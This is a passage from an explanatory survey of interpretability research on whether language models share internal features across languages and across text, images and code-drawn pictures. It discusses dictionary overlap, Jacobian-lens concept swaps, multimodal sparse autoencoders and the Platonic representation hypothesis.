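A high overlap can be misleading, as it was for Gemma. With the ordinary dictionary, about nine in ten of Gemma's active features were shared, yet swapping their values changed its most likely next token in 18–63% of cases, depending on the layer. The swap had this effect partly because it altered so many features at once. But in one check, values from a different mathematics problem disturbed Gemma about as little as values from the same problem, which suggests much of the overlap had little to do with the problem being solved.

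The new training changed only the dictionary, so researchers can raise measured similarity without changing the model. The most consistently shared features marked things like the end of a sentence or the start of the answer, not steps in the arithmetic. Bogdanov and Huang used small models and only 60 to 202 problems for each, so their results are better evidence of the risk of relying on overlap than of how larger models reason.

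Shared features also don't guarantee equal performance across languages. A model may answer a question correctly in English and get it wrong in a less common language. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced this problem in *Bridging the Language Gap*, using questions that require combining several facts. They found the facts in neurons shared across languages, but in lower-resource languages the attention heads failed to route information to those neurons. Retraining only the critical heads improved the answers, and the gains carried over between languages. If this holds more widely, circuit tracing misses the step where many failures occur.

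Harrasse and colleagues identified other weak points near the network's input and output. Their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble, and the features that produce words were less active in languages the model was weaker in. A model can therefore have a good shared representation but fail to reach it or to turn it into the right words.

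### Replacing Spanish with French

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an internal state is disposed to make the model say, now or later. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because it ignores what the remaining layers would do. The Jacobian lens approximates their effect with a matrix for each layer ℓ:

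J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The matrix J_ℓ measures how a small change in h_ℓ changes h_final, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual decoding step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

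The lens also gives each token a direction that researchers can edit. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of the internal state lies along each direction, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. They tried this on a prompt asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the antonym of "小" (small). The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the output from "大" (big) to "长" (long).

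Anthropic's researchers say this suggests that the model "in some sense" thinks in English. The edit is stronger evidence for this than a logit-lens reading, because changing the English-labelled direction changed the Chinese answer. But the label is only the word that the direction makes most likely, so a shared concept of bigness that lies closest to the English word would give the same result.

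In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. Throughout the question that followed, they swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet normally named Gabriel García Márquez, but it named Victor Hugo after a swap from Spanish to French. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text.

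In almost every trial across eight passages, the swap changed the model's answers to direct questions about the language and to questions that required reasoning from it. It had little effect on how the model continued the text or how well it spotted the intruding sentence. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence alone didn't show whether the model was using it.

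Sonnet therefore seems to represent "Spanish" as a concept that it can name and connect with facts, separately from whatever keeps its writing in Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an explainer of the work, describes these as two ways of using the same fact. The lens may miss parts of both, because it gives a word and its translations separate directions and doesn't detect anything the model isn't ready to put into words. Some trace of Spanish probably survived the swap, but not enough to preserve the answer about the author.

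When Lindsey and colleagues replaced language features in Haiku, the language of the output changed, so those features belong to the route that the Spanish–French swap left intact. Nobody prompted the edited model to name an author, so it isn't known whether the features also affect which language the model identifies.

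## Features shared by text, images and drawings written as code

The editing experiments all used text. A photograph contains no tokens, so it must be converted into vectors before a language model can process it.

### How an image enters a language model

Open vision-language models typically do this with an adapter, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues explain in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025). An image encoder, a separate network already trained on pictures, divides the image into patches and produces a vector for each. The adapter then converts these vectors to the form the language model expects. In the simplest case it is a single linear map:

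hᵢ = W·vᵢ + b

Here vᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i, W and b are numbers fitted during training, and hᵢ is the vector that enters the residual stream at that patch's position. The model combines these vectors and the text token vectors into one sequence, which its layers process as a whole.

The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at image and text positions, so researchers can apply a dictionary trained on text to either. The calculation always produces some list of active features, but the list is useful only if those features relate to the picture.

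The language part of Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, started out as a text-only model, whereas Gemma 3's had images in its original training. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) suggests that a language model trained on many images may also learn computations specific to images. Anthropic has not published Claude's design, so outsiders can't tell how the photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge reached Sonnet's middle layer, or how much Sonnet's training encouraged it to process pictures like text.

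### Drawings made of text

ASCII art is made of keyboard characters arranged into pictures. SVG is a code format that describes a picture as a list of shapes with positions, sizes and colours. In October 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for features that respond to both and to ordinary prose (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, *Visual Features Across Modalities*).

Researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, then removed any comments that said what the drawings showed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature fired on the eyes in both the ASCII and SVG faces and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. The SVG code represents an eye only as a small black circle at certain coordinates.

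The feature depended on what came before. An @ sign activated it only after lines that looked like the top of a head, and an SVG circle only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the drawing, the activation disappeared. This makes sense because the model processes the text in order, so it reached the eyes before anything that would identify them as part of a face.

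A dog drawn in SVG gave similar results in the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the version before training as an assistant). The model's features for eyes, mouth and nose also fired on the ASCII face. When the researchers moved the lines for the mouth away from the eyes, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar instead.

Tarng and colleagues then gave this model the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar drawing. They steered a "say smile" feature, which fires just before the model is likely to write "smile". They had found this feature using plain sentences. Setting it to a negative value produced a frown, and a weaker setting produced a straight mouth. A "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers. These features worked better for steering than ones that respond to a concept in the input.

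A feature found in prose can change the geometry of a drawing, which is good evidence that it abstracts from form. ASCII art and SVG code reach the model as ordinary text tokens, though, so this isn't evidence that features carry over from text to images. The model has probably also read many SVG smileys near the word "smile". The team found similar features on a dog that a person had drawn by hand, so the model probably hadn't just memorised its own style of drawing. But the examples were few and mostly concrete objects, and Anthropic presents them as preliminary.

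### Do text and photographs activate the same features?

If any models have features common to text and images, CLIP and similar ones should, because their training places matching pairs close together in a joint space. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on four of them. They gave each feature a modality score:

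m = (average activation on images) / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A score of 1 means the feature fires only on images, 0 means it fires only on text, and 0.5 means it fires equally on both. In all four models, nearly all the activation came from features with scores close to 0 or 1.

Yet many of these features had directions that were almost useless for telling images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the way the autoencoder selects features. It keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and images and text lie in different regions of the space, so a direction can have the same meaning in both but be selected in only one. The researchers also found pairs of features, one for images and one for text, with similar directions that fire on matching inputs. For example, an image feature for surfboards was linked to a group of text features for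 related descriptions.

Counting the features that fire on both text and images can miss some of what the two share. The main result is unlikely to be an accident of training. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points matched poorly overall (0.16, where 1 is identical), but the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of the activation, matched at 0.92. The disagreement between dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose found may also matter less for features that a model uses heavily.

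These results concern the final output of joint encoders. To study the layers of a language model, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained dictionaries on text and image positions together at four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Other models then summarised the image regions and the text that activated each feature most strongly. With an ordinary dictionary, 66–77% of the features with a usable summary had one for both images and text. But the two summaries agreed for only 29–33% of those, so about 20–25% of the features with a usable summary appeared to have the same meaning in both.

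A feature that fires on both text and images often doesn't represent one concept. In a modified dictionary from the same study, one feature responded to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. The modification, which encouraged each feature to cover one coherent region of an image, raised the rate of agreement to 32–37%. But fewer features fired on both kinds of input, so the overall proportion of shared features fell at three of the four layers.

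Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, found even fewer multimodal features. They examined the first 5,000 features of a dictionary for layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an open model, and classified 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, or about 5% of the features they could classify. They counted a feature as multimodal if the description of its top images and the description of its top texts had a similarity of at least 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would have given 223 multimodal features, and 0.9 only 23.

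Even the 132 could be too high, because the model that described the images also saw the accompanying text, and the model that described the text also saw the images, which may have made the descriptions more alike. The 5% and 20–25% figures come from different models, layers and definitions, so the difference between them is weak evidence of which model shares more features.

Comparing features on matching inputs avoids some of these problems. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1% of features in LLaVA 1.5 that were most active on pictures of an object with the 1% most active on text about it. The two sets overlapped for most of the objects examined, but this was an exploratory check.

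### Applying a text-trained dictionary to images

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the 2024 image result. The team connected CLIP's image encoder to the text-only Gemma-2-2b-it and trained only a linear adapter between them. Gemma's weights did not change, so the public dictionaries that other researchers had trained on text for its layers still fitted it.

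Each image became 256 vectors. At every layer, the team applied the dictionary to these vectors and measured how well it rebuilt them, how many features were active, and whether the features matched the picture. For the last test, they removed features that fired on too many inputs and took the three strongest that remained. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether any of these features' labels strongly matched something in the image.

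In the early layers, the dictionary reconstructed the image vectors poorly, too many features were active, and their labels seldom fitted the images. All three measures improved in later layers and levelled off around layer 18 of 26. From there on, the model represented images with a few suitable language features, although neither the model nor the dictionaries had been trained on images.

This is more systematic than Anthropic's handful of chosen photographs, since the label test used 1,000 examples. But the design leaves little room for any other outcome, because a frozen language model has only its language features and a successful adapter has to use them. A model whose weights can change during training might develop separate features for images. The late convergence also differs from Sonnet, where the right features already fired at the middle layer, though Sonnet is far larger and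 its design is unknown.

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, whose language part had been trained further on images. Human raters found that the proportion of features with matching text and image meanings rose in deeper layers. The researchers also tested whether directions found in text would change how the model processed images.

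They first tried directions found in images. They took the average internal activity for one class of picture, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at every image position. This worked well. When the model was given a picture of hay bales on a farm and steered towards "pizza", it described a picnic, still outdoors. They then tried two ways of deriving directions from the words for each class, but neither worked better than random directions.

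Rajaram and colleagues attribute this to timing. The features that images share with text appear mainly in later layers, after the model has already copied the information it uses from the image positions to the text positions. Erasing everything at the image positions after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions, though the test didn't measure their accuracy. If this also holds for Gemma, the shared features at layer 18 could accurately label activity that the model hardly uses.

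### Different circuits for the same task

Nikankin and colleagues studied the question by looking for circuits, the small sets of attention heads and neurons that a model needs for a task. They gave three open models five tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In one task, the models had to count the objects in a picture or in a list of words. In another, they had to say which country a landmark is in from its photograph or its name. For each version, the team found the smallest circuit that preserved over 80% of the model's performance.

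On average, the text and image circuits had only 18% of their components in common, after a correction for chance. The researchers then exchanged parts of the two circuits to see whether they did the same job:

| Part of the prompt | Components shared | Effect of exchanging them |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text in its place | Almost none | Performance fell to the level of random components |
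| The question | 12% | Little change |
| The last token, where the model answers | 38% | Little change |

This is consistent with the findings on shared features, because different neurons can write along the same direction in the residual stream. The successful exchanges also suggest that the components handling the question and the answer use compatible information. The models differ mainly in how they process the picture.

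Here too, representations at image positions resembled those of the matching text only in later layers. When the team copied these later representations back into earlier layers, accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. The same operation usually helped less on text prompts, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The figure is somewhat inflated because the team searched for the best pair of layers to copy between. Still, the result is some of the best evidence that text-like representations of images help a model when they are available early enough.

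### Weaker evidence than for languages

The evidence for features shared between text and images is weaker than for features shared between languages, especially in the editing experiments. Features from an English prompt changed Haiku's answers in French and Chinese, but directions from text had no useful effect at LLaVA-NeXT's image positions. The "say smile" feature did transfer, but only to drawings made of text tokens. Counts of shared features are also harder to interpret for images, because most estimates rely on another model to judge whether two descriptions match. For languages, researchers have compared translated sentences with unrelated ones in several models.

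Some of the gap may come from the inputs rather than the models. A good translation preserves nearly all of the original sentence's content, but a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Text and images could therefore have fewer features in common than two languages do, even in a model that shared features wherever possible.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

One proposed explanation for shared features is that text and images describe the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a common statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as models see only text or images of the world. They reason that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will work for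 all of them, and that larger models are more likely to find one that does.

The hypothesis concerns separate models, such as one trained only on text and one only on images. If both represent the world in much the same way, a simple adapter should connect them. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single linear map was enough for a language model to caption images and answer questions about them.

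Their main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the k most similar pictures according to a vision model, and for its caption, the k most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the proportion of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

sᵢ = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Averaged over all the pairs, this score was higher for language models that were better at predicting text.

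*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent objection, that the test was too easy. The test used only 1,024 image-caption pairs and compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each item. In a collection that small, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles, and both models will pick them. With millions of pairs, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

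For one combination of a vision model and a language model, the score was 0.135 on the original 1,024 image–caption pairs, meaning that the models shared a little over one neighbour in ten. It fell to 0.008 on 15 million pairs. That is still hundreds of times higher than chance, but two vision models or two language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between text and images held steady only when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words, so missing information in the captions can't fully explain the low agreement.

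Their other objection, that recent language models no longer become more like vision models as they improve, has weaker support. It held when they ranked the models by reasoning tests, but the trend partly continued when they used measures closer to text prediction. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement between text and image models remains far below agreement between models of the same kind.

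Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a narrower version of the hypothesis. Once they corrected for network size, the trend towards similar overall structure disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse test, and their results on larger collections support this. The hypothesis therefore makes it plausible that text and images share a feature for dogs, but gives much less reason to expect one for how a particular dog is sitting.
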